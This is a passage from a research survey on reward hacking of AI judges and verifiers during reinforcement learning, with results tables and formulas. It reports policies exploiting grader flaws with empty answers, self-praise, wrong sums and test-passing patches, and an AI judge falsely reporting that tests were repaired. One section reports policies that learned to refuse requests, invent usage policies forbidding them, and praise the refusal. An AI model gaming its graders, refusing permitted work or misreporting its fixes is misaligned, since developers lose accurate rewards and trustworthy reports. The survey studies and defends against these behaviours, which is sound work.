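Lyu and colleagues also used the AUROC to test how well each measure separates the kinds that a policy exploited from the rest. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen exploited kind has a higher value than a randomly chosen unexploited one, so guessing gives 0.5. In the 24 runs with the first four judges, it was 0.974 for exposure, 0.937 for FPR alone and 0.847 for propensity alone. Exposure's advantage over FPR is small (95% interval 0.020 to 0.055), probably because there are many kinds that a judge almost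 never accepts, and either measure rules these out. Among the kinds that a judge does accept, FPR was a much worse guide to which one the policy would exploit first.

The propensity has to be a frequency or a probability for the whole answer. When the researchers replaced it with the average log-probability per token, which favours short and repetitive answers, the AUROC fell to 0.543.

Two of the judges were the fine-tuned model from *From Accuracy to Robustness* and the general-purpose model it came from. The fine-tuned judge was more accurate on the policy's ordinary answers (98% against 93%), but it accepted a lone symbol on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the general-purpose judge. The same three versions of the policy were each trained on hard problems with each judge. All three runs with the fine-tuned judge led to exploitation, compared with one of the three with the general-purpose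 judge. That run was also the only one with the general-purpose judge in which any kind had an exposure above 1.92 rewards per step.

This figure is the lowest exposure among the kinds that a policy exploited in the main runs. Of the 21 seeded runs on hard problems, 13 had at least one kind at or above it, and the policy exploited the judge in 12 of those and in none of the other eight. The figure comes from one policy, a batch of 256 responses and a fixed number of steps, so it is not a general safety limit.

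Exposure also predicted when exploitation would begin. If $x$ is the expected number of wrongly rewarded responses per step at the start, the first exploitation came at about step

$$t \approx 281\,x^{-1.03}.$$

The exponent is close to −1, the value in the simple model. In the example, B would take over at about step 90. C alone would need more than 400 steps, which is more than any of these runs lasted.

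The 12 correct predictions are weaker evidence than 12 independent ones would be, because the runs began from only three versions of the policy and runs from the same version share their propensities. The artificial answers had also made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples.

### Predictions made before training

Six further runs address both weaknesses. Each started from its own version of the policy, seeded with only two kinds of empty answer that together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. Lyu and colleagues chose the pairs so that the policy produced one kind more often and the judge accepted the other more often. Before training, they recorded a prediction of which kind the policy would exploit first and the range of steps in which it would start. Where a table cell has two numbers, the first is for the predicted kind and the second is for the other.

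| Run | Propensity (%) | FPR (%) | Wrongly rewarded per step | Predicted step | Actual step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1, run 1 | 2.13, 0.59 | 61, 90 | 3.33, 1.35 | 44 to 153 | 60 |
| Pair 1, run 2 | 2.16, 0.39 | 61, 90 | 3.37, 0.89 | 43 to 151 | 50 |
| Pair 2, run 1 | 2.46, 0.66 | 69, 86 | 4.33, 1.46 | 33 to 117 | 40 |
| Pair 2, run 2 | 2.58, 0.56 | 69, 86 | 4.55, 1.24 | 32 to 111 | 40 |
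| Pair 3, run 1 | 1.40, 1.87 | 90, 30 | 3.23, 1.43 | 45 to 158 | 60 |
| Pair 3, run 2 | 1.59, 2.02 | 90, 30 | 3.66, 1.55 | 40 to 139 | 50 |

The policy exploited the predicted kind first in all six runs. Predicting from the FPR alone would have been wrong for pairs 1 and 2, and predicting from propensity alone would have been wrong for pair 3. Exploitation always began within the predicted range, but the ranges are wide, and it always began early, at 62% to 73% of the central estimate. Lyu and colleagues discarded versions of the policy in which the two kinds were too close to predict which would come first, so the six successes apply only to cases where one kind has at least twice the exposure of the other.

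### Why exploitation happened only on hard problems

Exploitation occurred in 12 of the main runs, all of which used hard problems. It didn't occur in any of the 12 runs on easy problems, even though some kinds of empty answer had exposures as high as 9.4 rewards per step in those runs.

The way GRPO compares answers within a group explains much of this. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted about 19% to 23% of responses to hard problems and 61% to 67% of responses to easy ones. For a group of eight, GRPO's formula then gives an accepted answer an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0 on a hard problem and 0.7 to 0.8 on an easy one. The same undeserved reward therefore moves the policy about 2.6 times as far on a hard problem as on an easy one.

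An empty answer also competes with the policy's ordinary answers. If the judge accepts a share $q$ of all responses, the average advantage of an empty answer is about

$$\frac{\mathrm{FPR}-q}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}.$$

At an FPR of 60%, the empty answer has an average advantage of 0.96 on hard problems ($q = 21\%$), so training makes it more probable. On easy problems ($q = 64\%$), its average advantage is −0.08, and training makes it slightly less probable because the policy gets more reward by trying to solve the problem. When Lyu and colleagues multiplied this average advantage by the propensity, the AUROC rose from 0.974 to 0.993. Most of the gain came from easy problems, where plain exposure overstates the danger.

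Part of the effect would remain in variants of GRPO that subtract the group's mean but don't divide by the standard deviation. Under these, an accepted answer would still get about twice as large an advantage on hard problems as on easy ones. The two sets of problems came from different mixtures of sources, so difficulty may not be the whole cause, but the difference in acceptance rates was just as clear among problems from a single source.

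A developer may want to drop easy prompts because the policy learns nothing from a group in which the judge accepts every answer. These results suggest that dropping them concentrates training on the prompts where a wrongly accepted answer gains the most.

### How another flaw can take over later

The exposures describe the starting policy, and they are no longer a good guide once the first exploited answer has spread. Lyu and colleagues carried out the main runs, six runs with recorded predictions, and four runs in which they blocked one kind of answer. The policy exploited the judge in 22 of these runs, and in six of the 22 it later exploited another kind of answer as well. In all six, the judge accepted the later kind more often than the first.

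In pair 2 in the table, the judge accepts 69% of answers of the kind that the policy exploits first. When that kind fills nearly every group, the average acceptance rate is also about 69%, so one more answer of the same kind has no average advantage. An answer of the rival kind, with an FPR of 86%, has an average advantage of about 0.37. The policy therefore moves to the rival kind, provided it still writes such answers occasionally. In run 1, it began to exploit the rival kind ten steps after the first kind, and in run 2, 130 steps after it. In the first run with pair 1, the policy stopped writing answers of the rival kind before training could reinforce them, and the first kind stayed dominant.

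The rival flaws that took over in these runs had starting exposures of 0.89 to 1.46, lower than those of any flaw that a policy exploited first. A low starting exposure therefore makes an early takeover unlikely but does not rule out a later one. FPR matters more as training goes on, because the policy tends to move towards the most reliably rewarded of the flaws it still triggers.

### Blocking one flaw

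A developer who knows about a flaw can add a rule that rejects the answers that trigger it. Lyu and colleagues simulated such a patch by repeating four of their runs, each with one kind of answer blocked. They again recorded their predictions in advance, and chose runs in which exposure and FPR predicted different kinds of answer.

In two runs, the kind of flaw with the highest false positive rate was blocked. This did not change which flaw the policy exploited first, because the policy had not been exploiting the blocked kind. A test of the judge alone would have ranked the blocked kind first for repair.

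In the other two runs, they blocked the kind that the policy had exploited first. The policy then exploited a different kind, starting only 10 or 20 steps later than before. In one run this was the kind with the next highest exposure, as predicted. In the other, the predicted kind had an FPR of 30%, but the judge already accepted 26% of all responses, so exploiting that kind would have brought hardly any advantage. The policy instead exploited the kind ranked third by exposure, which was only slightly below the second (2.04 against 2.15 rewards per step). Predictions based on FPR alone would have been wrong in all four runs.

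The delays were short partly because the researchers had seeded 14 kinds of empty answer, so another was usually available. A patch could help much more if the judge had only one common flaw.

### Planted biases in rubric judges

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) left the policy as it was and planted known flaws in the judge. A 27-billion-parameter model graded answers by a rubric, on a scale from 0 to 1. A second copy of the model checked for one irrelevant feature, and the system added a bonus of 0.5 to the score if the copy found that feature. The researchers tracked the rubric score and the bonus separately, so they could see when the total kept rising but the rubric score did not.

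Researchers trained a policy with 4 billion parameters on two tasks, following instructions and answering health questions, and planted four biases in the judge for each task. The biases favoured particular words, a warm tone, self-praise or a fixed format. To explain when the policy found each bias, the researchers calculated an odds ratio from the first 60 training steps. This is the odds that a good answer had the favoured feature divided by the odds that a poor answer had it.

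| Task | Planted bias | Exploitation begins at step | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Tone | 68 | 1.02 |
| Health | Words | 91 | 0.91 |
| Instructions | Words | 116 | 1.09 |
| Instructions | Format | 301 | 0.86 |
| Health | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |
| Instructions | Tone | not observed | not reported |
| Health | Format | not observed | not reported |

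The judge paid the same bonus for every feature, so the size of the bonus cannot explain why exploitation began at step 68 in one run and step 478 in another. Wang and colleagues argue that a feature spreads sooner if it tends to accompany good answers, because training then reinforces both together. The odds ratio therefore resembles the conditional advantage that Egashira and colleagues measured for their trigger phrases. The pattern is suggestive, but it comes from six runs, and the odds ratio is based on the early part of each run rather than on the policy before training.

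Wang and colleagues suggest that the policy never exploited two of the biases because the feature was too rare in that kind of answer for the policy to discover its value. They do not compare the starting propensities of the eight features, so this is only a hypothesis, but it would fit the account by Lyu and colleagues.

Their experiments also vary the size of the undeserved reward, which an accept-or-reject judge keeps fixed. When they raised the bonus from 0.3 to 1.0, exploitation of the word bias in health answers began at step 70 instead of 133, and exploitation of the format bias at step 262 instead of 316. Exposure counts all undeserved rewards equally, but for a judge that gives graded scores, the size of each error also matters.

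Once exploitation began, the policy's ability to produce a feature limited how fast that feature spread. When Wang and colleagues asked the untrained policy for each feature, it produced the words, tone and self-praise 95% to 100% of the time, but the fixed format only 66% of the time. The format also spread slowly in training, taking about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30% of answers, whatever the size of the bonus.

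The flaws that the policy found last did the most damage. On a separate test of following instructions, the policy scored 33.3 after training without a planted bias and 23.7 after training with the self-praise bias. On health questions, the scores were 47.4 and 36.1. On both tests, the policy trained with the self-praise bias ended below its starting score and below every policy that exploited another bias. The self-praise bias also arises without being planted. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mentions earlier training runs in which models fooled rubric judges with wordy evaluations of their own work.

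### Policies without seeded flaws

In the experiments of Lyu and colleagues, the policies exploited flaws only because the researchers had raised the propensities. Without seeding, the policy gave one of the 14 kinds of empty answer just 19 times in 174,760 responses. Even if a judge had accepted every one, the exposure would have been

$$256 \times \frac{19}{174{,}760} \approx 0.028$$

rewards per step, about 70 times lower than that of any kind that a policy exploited first in the main runs. The researchers confirmed this by training unseeded policies against the most vulnerable judge, which led to exploitation in none of three runs, compared with all three of the matching seeded runs. In another unseeded run, against the fine-tuned judge from *From Accuracy to Robustness*, the policy produced five such answers in 76,800 responses and exploited nothing. A search would have found serious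 flaws in both judges, but for this policy and 300 steps of training those flaws were harmless.

Other policies have found such flaws by themselves. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, the 7-billion-parameter policy began to exploit the fine-tuned judge after about 450 iterations. Training used 8,192 responses per batch, so this took about 3.7 million responses if each iteration was one batch. Zhao and colleagues began their study after a training run against Qwen2.5-72B collapsed into responses of fewer than 30 tokens that only announced a solution. Neither study reports how often the policy gave such answers before training, so they don't show whether exposure would have predicted the result.

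We can only extrapolate how the unseeded policy of Lyu and colleagues would behave in a larger run. Even if all 19 answers were of one kind and the judge accepted them all, their timing formula gives about 11,000 steps for an exposure of 0.028. But the formula is based on exposures of 1.92 and above. If the probability of an empty answer grew exponentially instead, empty answers would take only a little over twice as long to spread from the natural rate as from a seeded rate of 2%. Lyu and colleagues found that exposure matched the observed timing better than a measure based on exponential growth did, with absolute rank correlations of 0.84 and 0.73 respectively. With only 14 cases of exploitation, this is weak support for extrapolating by a factor of 70.

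With a larger batch of 8,192 responses per step, the unseeded policy would give up to 0.9 empty answers per step, instead of one every 36 steps. Each would count for less if the update averages over the batch, so the policy might not change any faster on average, but it would receive the undeserved rewards regularly. Training can also change how likely an answer is for reasons unrelated to the judge's flaw. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) describes correct answers too improbable to appear in any realistic sample, and notes that training can still raise their probability until they appear. The same could happen to a wrong answer that the judge accepts.

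Lyu and colleagues tested only one 1.5-billion-parameter policy on mathematics problems with integer answers, and their detectors recognize only the 14 kinds of answer they had listed. A more capable policy might find a flaw that is not on any list. Even for a known kind, finding no cases in a sample of 4,000 responses is consistent with a propensity of up to 0.075%. At that upper limit, such an answer would appear on average about once every five steps with 256 responses per step, and about six times per step with 8,192.

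## Why an invariant judge can still reward wrong answers

A judge that accepts every answer never changes its verdict, so its average-case and worst-case invariance are both 100% for any set of rewrites. But it is useless as a reward, because under GRPO a policy learns nothing from a group in which the judge accepts every answer. Premise 4 of the argument for a safe reward, that verdicts which survive rewording track quality, fails completely for this judge.

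Every genuine flip reveals an error, since one of the two verdicts must be wrong. A flip rate of 5% therefore means that at least 2.5% of the verdicts in the test are wrong. But a low flip rate sets no upper limit on errors. Suppose a question has 100 possible final answers, and a judge gives the same verdict to every wording of each answer. There are $2^{100}$ such judges, all perfectly invariant, and only one accepts the right answer and rejects the other 99.

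### One wrong sum

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) gives an example of a mistake that rewording tests would probably miss. In a math problem, Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter, and the question asks for the total. A policy in training correctly worked out that Peter drew 8 and Quincy drew 28, but then wrote that 5 + 8 + 28 = 31 instead of 41. The judge, a 7-billion-parameter model, accepted the answer with a score of 0.82 out of 1.

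Every faithful rewrite of this answer still ends in 31, which is wrong. If the judge accepts fluent solutions without checking the last sum, it will also accept a hundred fluent paraphrases, and a tester will record its verdict as stable. If a search found a wording that the judge rejects, the test would count the changed verdict against the judge, even though rejecting the answer is correct.

A policy can vary the meaning of an answer as well as the wording. Some attempts may skip a step, misread a number or add incorrectly, and GRPO will reinforce any of these attempts that the judge accepts.

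### Training without a reference answer

Wang measured this effect by training two small policies, Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on the grade-school math problems in GSM8K. After fine-tuning on 2,000 correct solutions, the policies solved 33% and 61% of 200 held-out problems. Seven judges were at least as large as the policies they graded. An eighth judge, with 0.6 billion parameters, graded only the larger policy. Each judge saw a problem and a solution, but no reference answer, and had to say whether the final answer was correct. The reward, between 0 and 1, rose with the judge's preference for "yes" over "no". Wang ran 12 combinations of judge and policy two to four times each. Every run had 150 to 250 GRPO steps, 64 answers per step and no KL penalty.

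To count acceptances, Wang set a threshold for each combination at which the judge accepted 80% of the policy's right answers before training. The depth of hacking is the later rise in the FPR, as a share of the largest rise possible:

$$h = \frac{\mathrm{FPR}-\mathrm{FPR}_0}{1-\mathrm{FPR}_0}.$$

For example, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judge accepted 27% of the 0.5B policy's wrong answers at first and 86% later, which gives a depth of about 0.8. The table lists the combinations by the judge's AUC before training, the probability that the judge scores a random right answer above a random wrong one. Acceptance and accuracy are percentages on the held-out problems, and depth is the average over steps 101 to 150.

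| Judge | Policy | AUC | Accepted at the start | Accepted at step 150 | Accuracy at step 150 | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.5B | 0.885 | 47 | 58 | 33 | 0.37 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.5B | 0.873 | 66 | 78 | 61 | 0.41 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.5B | 0.844 | 57 | 91 | 25 | 0.82 |
| Llama 8B | 0.5B | 0.842 | 60 | 88 | 30 | 0.67 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.5B | 0.829 | 59 | 94 | 21 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 1.5B | 0.808 | 69 | 90 | 59 | 0.65 |
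| Llama 3B | 0.5B | 0.762 | 60 | 91 | 11 | 0.83 |
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.5B | 0.759 | 62 | 100 | 2 | 0.99 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.5B | 0.740 | 68 | 100 | 9 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1.5B | 0.702 | not logged | not logged | 46.5 | 0.98 |
| Llama 3B | 1.5B | 0.697 | 65 | 93 | 44 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.5B | 0.677 | 78 | 99 | 43 | 0.97 |

Acceptance rose in all 11 combinations for which Wang logged it. Accuracy, averaged over the runs of a combination, rose by at most 3.7 points. That gain is about one standard error for 200 problems, and it was the best of more than 20 checks during training. Single runs gained up to 8.5 points, so Wang does not rule out small improvements. The policies got much worse under most of the weaker judges.

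These accuracies are for greedy answers, written at temperature zero. By contrast, the answers that the policies sampled at random during training became more accurate in 11 of the 12 combinations. Wang examined four of these at step 50. With the 3B Qwen2.5 judge, the 1.5B policy's accuracy on held-out problems had risen by 23 points for sampled answers but only 3.5 points for greedy ones (95% interval −2.4 to 9.4). The policy had mostly learned to give its most likely answer more often. A developer who watched reward and training accuracy rise together could easily have missed that the policy's ability to solve the problems had improved little, if at all.

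The accepted mistakes were ordinary. An AI agent classified 220 accepted answers that had counted as wrong. Of these, 127 had a wrong plan, 54 had an arithmetic slip, and 28 misread a quantity. Nine of the remaining 11 were right or defensible. In all but one combination, the wrong answers the judge accepted were shorter than those it rejected, so padding does not explain the result either.

### A control with the correct reward

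Training might have failed to raise accuracy because the policies were too small or the runs too short. Wang therefore repeated the training with correct verdicts as the reward, in two runs for each policy, and tested the trained policies on 500 held-out problems.

With correct rewards, the larger policy gained 5.4 points (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6), so its lack of progress under the judges was due to their rewards. The smaller policy gained only 2.2 points (−1.5 to 5.9), too little to distinguish from zero. Even a perfect judge might not have improved it within 150 steps, so its flat accuracy under the best judge is no evidence against that judge. Its collapse under the weakest judges is evidence against them, because its accuracy fell from 33% to 9% under one and 2% under another, but stayed near 33% with correct rewards.

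### Whether the judge or the gap matters

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, argue that judge hacking gets worse when the judge is weaker than the policy. If the gap in ability decides the outcome, a judge much stronger than its policy should take longer to hack. Wang tested this with two pairs of models: a 3B Qwen2.5 judge with about six times as many parameters as its 0.5B policy, and a 7B judge with about five times as many as its 1.5B policy. The pair with the larger gap was hacked sooner, reaching a depth of hacking of 0.3 after about 17 steps, compared with 45 for the other.

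The eventual depth of hacking was lower for judges that were better at separating right from wrong answers at the start. The rank correlation between this depth and the judge's initial AUC was −0.69 over the 12 combinations (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). Within each model family, the depth was also lower for the larger judge. Across families, size alone was a poor predictor of depth, which ranged from 0.37 to 0.85 for judges with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

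Wang cautions that, with 12 combinations, the data cannot formally separate the influence of the judge's AUC from that of the gap, and that the interval for the correlation is too narrow because several combinations share a judge or a policy. AUC also does not explain some differences. With the 1.5B policy, the Qwen3 judge and the 3B Llama judge had almost the same AUC, but hacking reached a depth of 0.98 with one and 0.80 with the other. The only judge smaller than its policy solved the problems about as well as the policy did, so the study hardly tests the situation that worries Kenton and colleagues. The study used only one kind of problem, and all the judges answered with a single word and no reasoning. Wang also chose some of the measures after seeing earlier results.

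The policies had moved far from their starting points by the time hacking was under way. When the depth reached 0.3, the KL divergence from the starting policy was 5.0 to 7.3 nats for the 0.5B policy with the 3B judge, and 13.5 to 15.8 nats for the 1.5B policy with the 7B judge (based on only two of four runs). Wrongly accepted answers rose from about a fifth of the 0.5B policy's answers at the start to roughly a third at that point, an increase that needs less than 0.1 nats by the binary KL bound. Most of the divergence must have come from other changes, such as the greater consistency of the sampled answers. A KL limit tight enough to rule out the increase in wrongly accepted answers would have left the policy almost no room to learn.

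Before training, the judges accepted between 16% and 56% of the policies' wrong answers. The policies could therefore be rewarded for wrong answers from the first step, without having to discover rare flips in the judges' verdicts.

### Stronger policies and several judges

Training against an imperfect judge can improve a policy's accuracy for a while. Kenton and colleagues trained a policy from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The policy's accuracy started slightly below the judge's own, which was about 67%, and peaked at about 73%, compared with 77% when it trained on correct verdicts. After the peak, its accuracy fell while its reward kept rising, a pattern known as overoptimization.

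In this experiment the reward was the average of eight independent verdicts on each answer. Averaging removes much of the repeat noise, but it cannot remove a mistake that the judge makes all eight times. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found the same limitation in essay grading, where scoring an essay repeatedly gave a more precise estimate of a score that was still too high or too low. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) also reports that judges with very repeatable verdicts often strongly favour an answer because of its position.

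Adding judges from other companies helps less than one might hope. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, grade its own answers to GSM8K problems, then trained it to prefer the ones it had accepted. The answer format discouraged reasoning, which kept accuracy low. Acceptance rose from 72% to 94% while accuracy stayed at about 20%. When Zhou instead rewarded exact matches with the correct answer, acceptance did not rise faster than accuracy.

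Zhou then gave the policy's wrong answers to judges not used in training. A Llama model accepted 48% of the wrong answers the policy gave before training and 57% of those it gave afterward. For a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, the acceptance rate rose from 57% to 77%. Even for a panel that accepted an answer only if a Qwen, a Llama and a Gemma model all accepted it, the rate rose from 44% to 55%. The policy had learned mistakes that many models accept, so agreement among judges is weak evidence that their verdict is correct.

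The harm depends on how many wrong answers are left to accept. If the policy's accuracy is $a$, the judge's acceptance rate exceeds it by

$$(1-a)\,\mathrm{FPR} - a\,\mathrm{FNR},$$

which is at most $1-a$. At 20% accuracy the gap can reach 80 points, and at 84% it can reach only 16. When Zhou let the model reason step by step, its accuracy was 84% and the gap was just 9 points.

The judge, Qwen3-4B, still accepted 72% of the wrong answers when told to recompute the solution and compare. It accepted 1.2% when it had to commit to its own answer before using the one it was grading, so its mistakes did not come from an inability to do the calculations.

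### Changes that should alter the verdict

A rewording test cannot expose the judge that accepted 31 as the sum, but a different change to the answer can. If the tester replaces 31 with 41 and the judge accepts both, it has made a mistake, because the two answers cannot both be right. The tester does not even need to know which is correct. Sensitivity is the share of such changes to which a judge reacts,

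$$R(J,C) = \Pr_{x,\,c\sim C}\big[J(c(x)) \neq J(x)\big],$$

where $C$ is a distribution over changes that alter the correct verdict.

*A Judge Should Know What Changed* proves that a judge can have any combination of invariance and sensitivity, so you can't infer one from a high value of the other. The invented judges below grade three answers to the question about the pictures. The first is a correct solution that contains the phrase "we add up", the second rewords it without that phrase, and the third is the first with the total changed to 31.

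| The judge accepts | 41 | 41, reworded | 31 | Stable under rewording? | Reacts to the wrong sum? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only right answers | accept | accept | reject | yes | yes |
| Everything | accept | accept | accept | yes | no |
| Only the exact model solution | accept | reject | reject | no | yes |
| Anything with "we add up" | accept | reject | accept | no | no |
| Only wrong answers | reject | reject | accept | yes | yes |

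The judge in the last row passes both tests although every verdict is wrong. A good test therefore specifies which version the judge should accept, as well as requiring the verdicts to differ. The workbench by Hassell and colleagues requires this for each change that should affect the verdict. *BabelJudge* (2026) makes changes that should only worsen an answer, such as altering its numbers, deleting its last sentences or removing names, so the original should be the better version. It also pads answers with repeated sentences to catch judges that reward length. The Judge Reliability Harness has a test of this kind alongside its rewording tests.

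Real judges often do well on invariance and poorly on sensitivity. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* tested seven judges on whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. Some edits widened a claim, for example from one river basin to all basins, and others removed a "may" or added a "substantially". Three people independently checked that each edit made the claim too strong. The judges gave graded scores, and the researchers chose a cut-off for each judge that kept its invariance above 90%. On average, the judges kept their verdict on 94.5% of the harmless changes but detected only 31.9% of the harmful ones.

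Choosing a judge by its invariance would have been a mistake here, because GLM-4.7-Flash and Llama 4 Scout tied for the highest invariance, at 97.9%, but had the lowest sensitivity, at 16.8% and 9.3%. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest sensitivity, 56.1%, with an invariance of 91.7%, and even it missed more than two in five of the harmful edits. Part of the difference between judges may come from the cut-offs, because a stricter cut-off can raise invariance and lower sensitivity in the same judge. The invariance figures also rest on only 96 items.

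Judges can also give the same verdict when their instructions change. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the grading criterion for answers to health questions and left the answers alone, so every verdict should have changed. Only 16.8% of verdicts changed for answers from a Gemma model, and 32.2% for answers from a Llama model. A small model, Mistral-7B, wrote the reversed criteria, and some may not have been true opposites, but it would take many bad reversals to explain figures this low. A judge whose verdict stays the same when its criterion is reversed would look stable in a test that only reworded the criterion.

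A high sensitivity, like a high invariance rate, is limited by the tester's choice of changes. A test that alters final numbers checks for arithmetic slips, but most of the mistakes that fooled Wang's judges were faulty plans. Wang checked how well several measurements taken before training predicted the eventual depth of hacking, over eight combinations of judge and policy. The correlation was 0.76 for AUC, 0.57 for the ability to detect a wrong last step and 0.60 for the share of wrong answers accepted after rewriting (with signs adjusted so that a positive value means a correct prediction). Eight combinations are too few to rank these measures firmly, but the result gives no reason to think that a few planted errors can replace comparing the judge's verdicts with correct labels on the policy's own answers.

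### Judges of answers that nobody can check

For open-ended questions, where correct labels are scarce, developers often have the judge apply a rubric. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on medical and scientific questions, using either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B) to apply the rubrics. A panel of three frontier models then checked which criteria the answers met.

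With the weak judge, the reward rose steeply while the panel's score levelled off. The researchers looked at the criteria the judge had newly marked as met since the previous check, 25 steps earlier. Early in training, the three panel members unanimously rejected 39% of these in medicine and 63% in science. By the end, they rejected 65% and 75%. With the strong judge, the shares stayed between 15% and 28% and did not grow. The weak judge typically erred by accepting half of a two-part requirement, crediting a claim the answer only implied, or accepting a related idea in place of the required one. A faithful paraphrase of the answer keeps these faults, so a judge can make the same mistake on every paraphrase.

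A better judge did not solve the whole problem, because the rubrics were incomplete. In the medical run with the strong judge, the panel preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained policy's answers on 78.4% when it judged overall quality without the rubric. On a seven-point scale, the trained answers were 1.07 points more complete, but 0.85 points less accurate and 2.91 points less concise. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was for including something, and less than 9% was for being correct or leaving something out. A judge could apply such a rubric without errors or flips and still reward worse answers.

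The exact figures are uncertain because the panel also consisted of language models and the researchers trained each policy only once. But they also compared the policies on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. By step 450, the policy trained with the weak judge had lost a quarter of its improvement on HealthBench, while the one trained with the strong judge was still improving.

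Even a stronger model that checks the results can share the judge's blind spot. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* used gpt-oss-120b as the standard of quality and trained smaller judges to imitate it, some of which reasoned before giving a score. This training greatly narrowed the gap between the two types of judge in how well they agreed with the standard on a fixed set of answers, but they still had very different effects as rewards. Policies trained with the non-reasoning judges scored higher and higher with their own judge but lower with gpt-oss-120b. Policies trained with the reasoning judges scored very highly with both.

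When the researchers read the high-scoring answers, they found that the policies had learned to refuse the request, invent a usage policy that forbade it, and add an assessment that praised the refusal. One 8-billion-parameter policy won about 90% of comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash in creative writing, with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

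## Searching for flips before training and repairing the judge

A flip rate from random rewrites measures how often a judge is inconsistent but doesn't identify what to repair. A search finds specific answers that the judge gets wrong, which the developer can work on before training starts. It can also find flips too rare to appear in a random sample. If the tester knows the correct verdict for every answer, a search can expose mistakes that no rewording would reveal, such as accepting 31 as the sum of 5, 8 and 28.

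### Fuzzing a verifier

Software engineers often fuzz a program, which means running it on large numbers of generated inputs, many of them malformed or misleading, to see where it fails. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) fuzzed verifiers, which are programs that check answers by rule. A verifier's false positives reward a policy in the same way as an AI judge's.

Ray wrote a faulty and a strict verifier for each of three tasks: simple arithmetic, tool calls (structured requests to another program, for example to send an email) and short Python functions. The faults imitate common shortcuts. The faulty arithmetic verifier takes the first number in an answer instead of the final one. The faulty tool-call verifier checks that the required fields exist but not what they contain, and the faulty code verifier accepts a program that only prints the expected output.

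Ray's fuzzer generates test cases by starting from a task with a known answer and applying one kind of change at a time. A math answer might contradict itself or give the right result as a percentage. A tool call might name the wrong tool, and a Python function might return stored answers that work only for the tests the policy can see. Each case is labeled correct or incorrect, so the test can catch a verifier that makes the same mistake every time. Both verifiers then grade each case. Ray repeated this ten times with different samples of cases and averaged the results.

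| Task | Wrong answers per run | FPR of faulty verifier (%) | FPR of strict verifier (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 120 | 83.2 | 0 |
| Tool calls | 500 | 86.9 | 0 |
| Code | 100 | 55.7 | 0 |

Ray stresses that the zeros hold only for the generated cases. By the rule of $3/n$, a run with no false positives among 120 wrong answers is compatible with an FPR of up to 2.5% on new cases from the same generator. Such a run also does not test for mistakes that the generator cannot produce. The tool-call and code cases contained no correct answers, so a verifier that rejected everything would also have scored zero. In a separate test with 20 programs, the strict code verifier did accept all four correct ones.

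When Ray tried the cases on existing open-source tools, jsonschema accepted none of 80 wrong tool calls because it could not read any of them. A report of a false-positive rate therefore needs to include the share of inputs the verifier could read and the share of right answers it accepted.

Fuzzing can also show which repair is worth making. Ray added checks to the faulty tool-call verifier one at a time. Checking the tool's name reduced the false positives among 500 wrong answers from 437 to 374, and then checking the values in the fields reduced them to 187. Three format checks removed the rest. The reduction from each check depends on the order, because a check can only remove mistakes that the earlier ones missed.

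In another experiment, between 51% and 89% of the fuzzer's initial cases, depending on the task, fooled the faulty verifier but not the strict one. The fuzzer kept those cases and varied them, and after one round every case fooled only the faulty verifier.

The main limitation is that Ray built the faults into the verifiers and designed the fuzzer to produce answers that would trigger them. The experiments show that fuzzing quickly finds known kinds of fault, but not how many faults a real verifier has or whether a fuzzer would find a kind nobody had thought of.

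### Faults that nobody planted

In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) looked for faults in the existing tests for coding tasks. Each task asks a model to fix a reported problem in a program, and the model succeeds if its patch passes the tests. Rajan had a language model write up to three patches per task that would pass the tests without solving the problem. He then ran each patch that passed and compared its behavior with the reference fix's. He counted a task as hackable if its tests accepted a patch that behaved differently.

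When Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the patches, 11 of 49 tasks (22.4%) were hackable. With the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5, three runs found 28, 29 and 28 hackable tasks, and 35 were hackable in at least one run. Rajan concludes that this rate reflects both the tests and the attacking model, so anyone who reports one should name the model and repeat the search.

Not every difference in behavior is a mistake. In the runs with the stronger model, only about 22% of tasks showed the difference on an input described in the original problem report. The comparison with the reference fix was still essential. When Rajan left that fix out of the attacking model's instructions, 31% of the patches that passed were the correct fix.

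Repairing the tests proved harder than finding the faults. Rajan had a language model write new tests to block the wrong patches, but the correct reference fix failed 61.9% of them. An AI judge reported that seven hackable tasks had been repaired, but running the tests showed that only one had. Rajan got much better results by keeping only tests that the reference fix passed and the wrong patch failed. In one set of training data, this produced a working test for 290 of 324 wrong patches.

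### Reward models under 28 transformations

A developer can repair a set of tests by adding another, but usually has to retrain a reward model to repair it. Wu and colleagues built reWordBench to measure how fragile reward models are, then tried to train a less fragile one. reWordBench applies 28 transformations of three types to RewardBench, a collection of prompts that each come with a better and a worse response.

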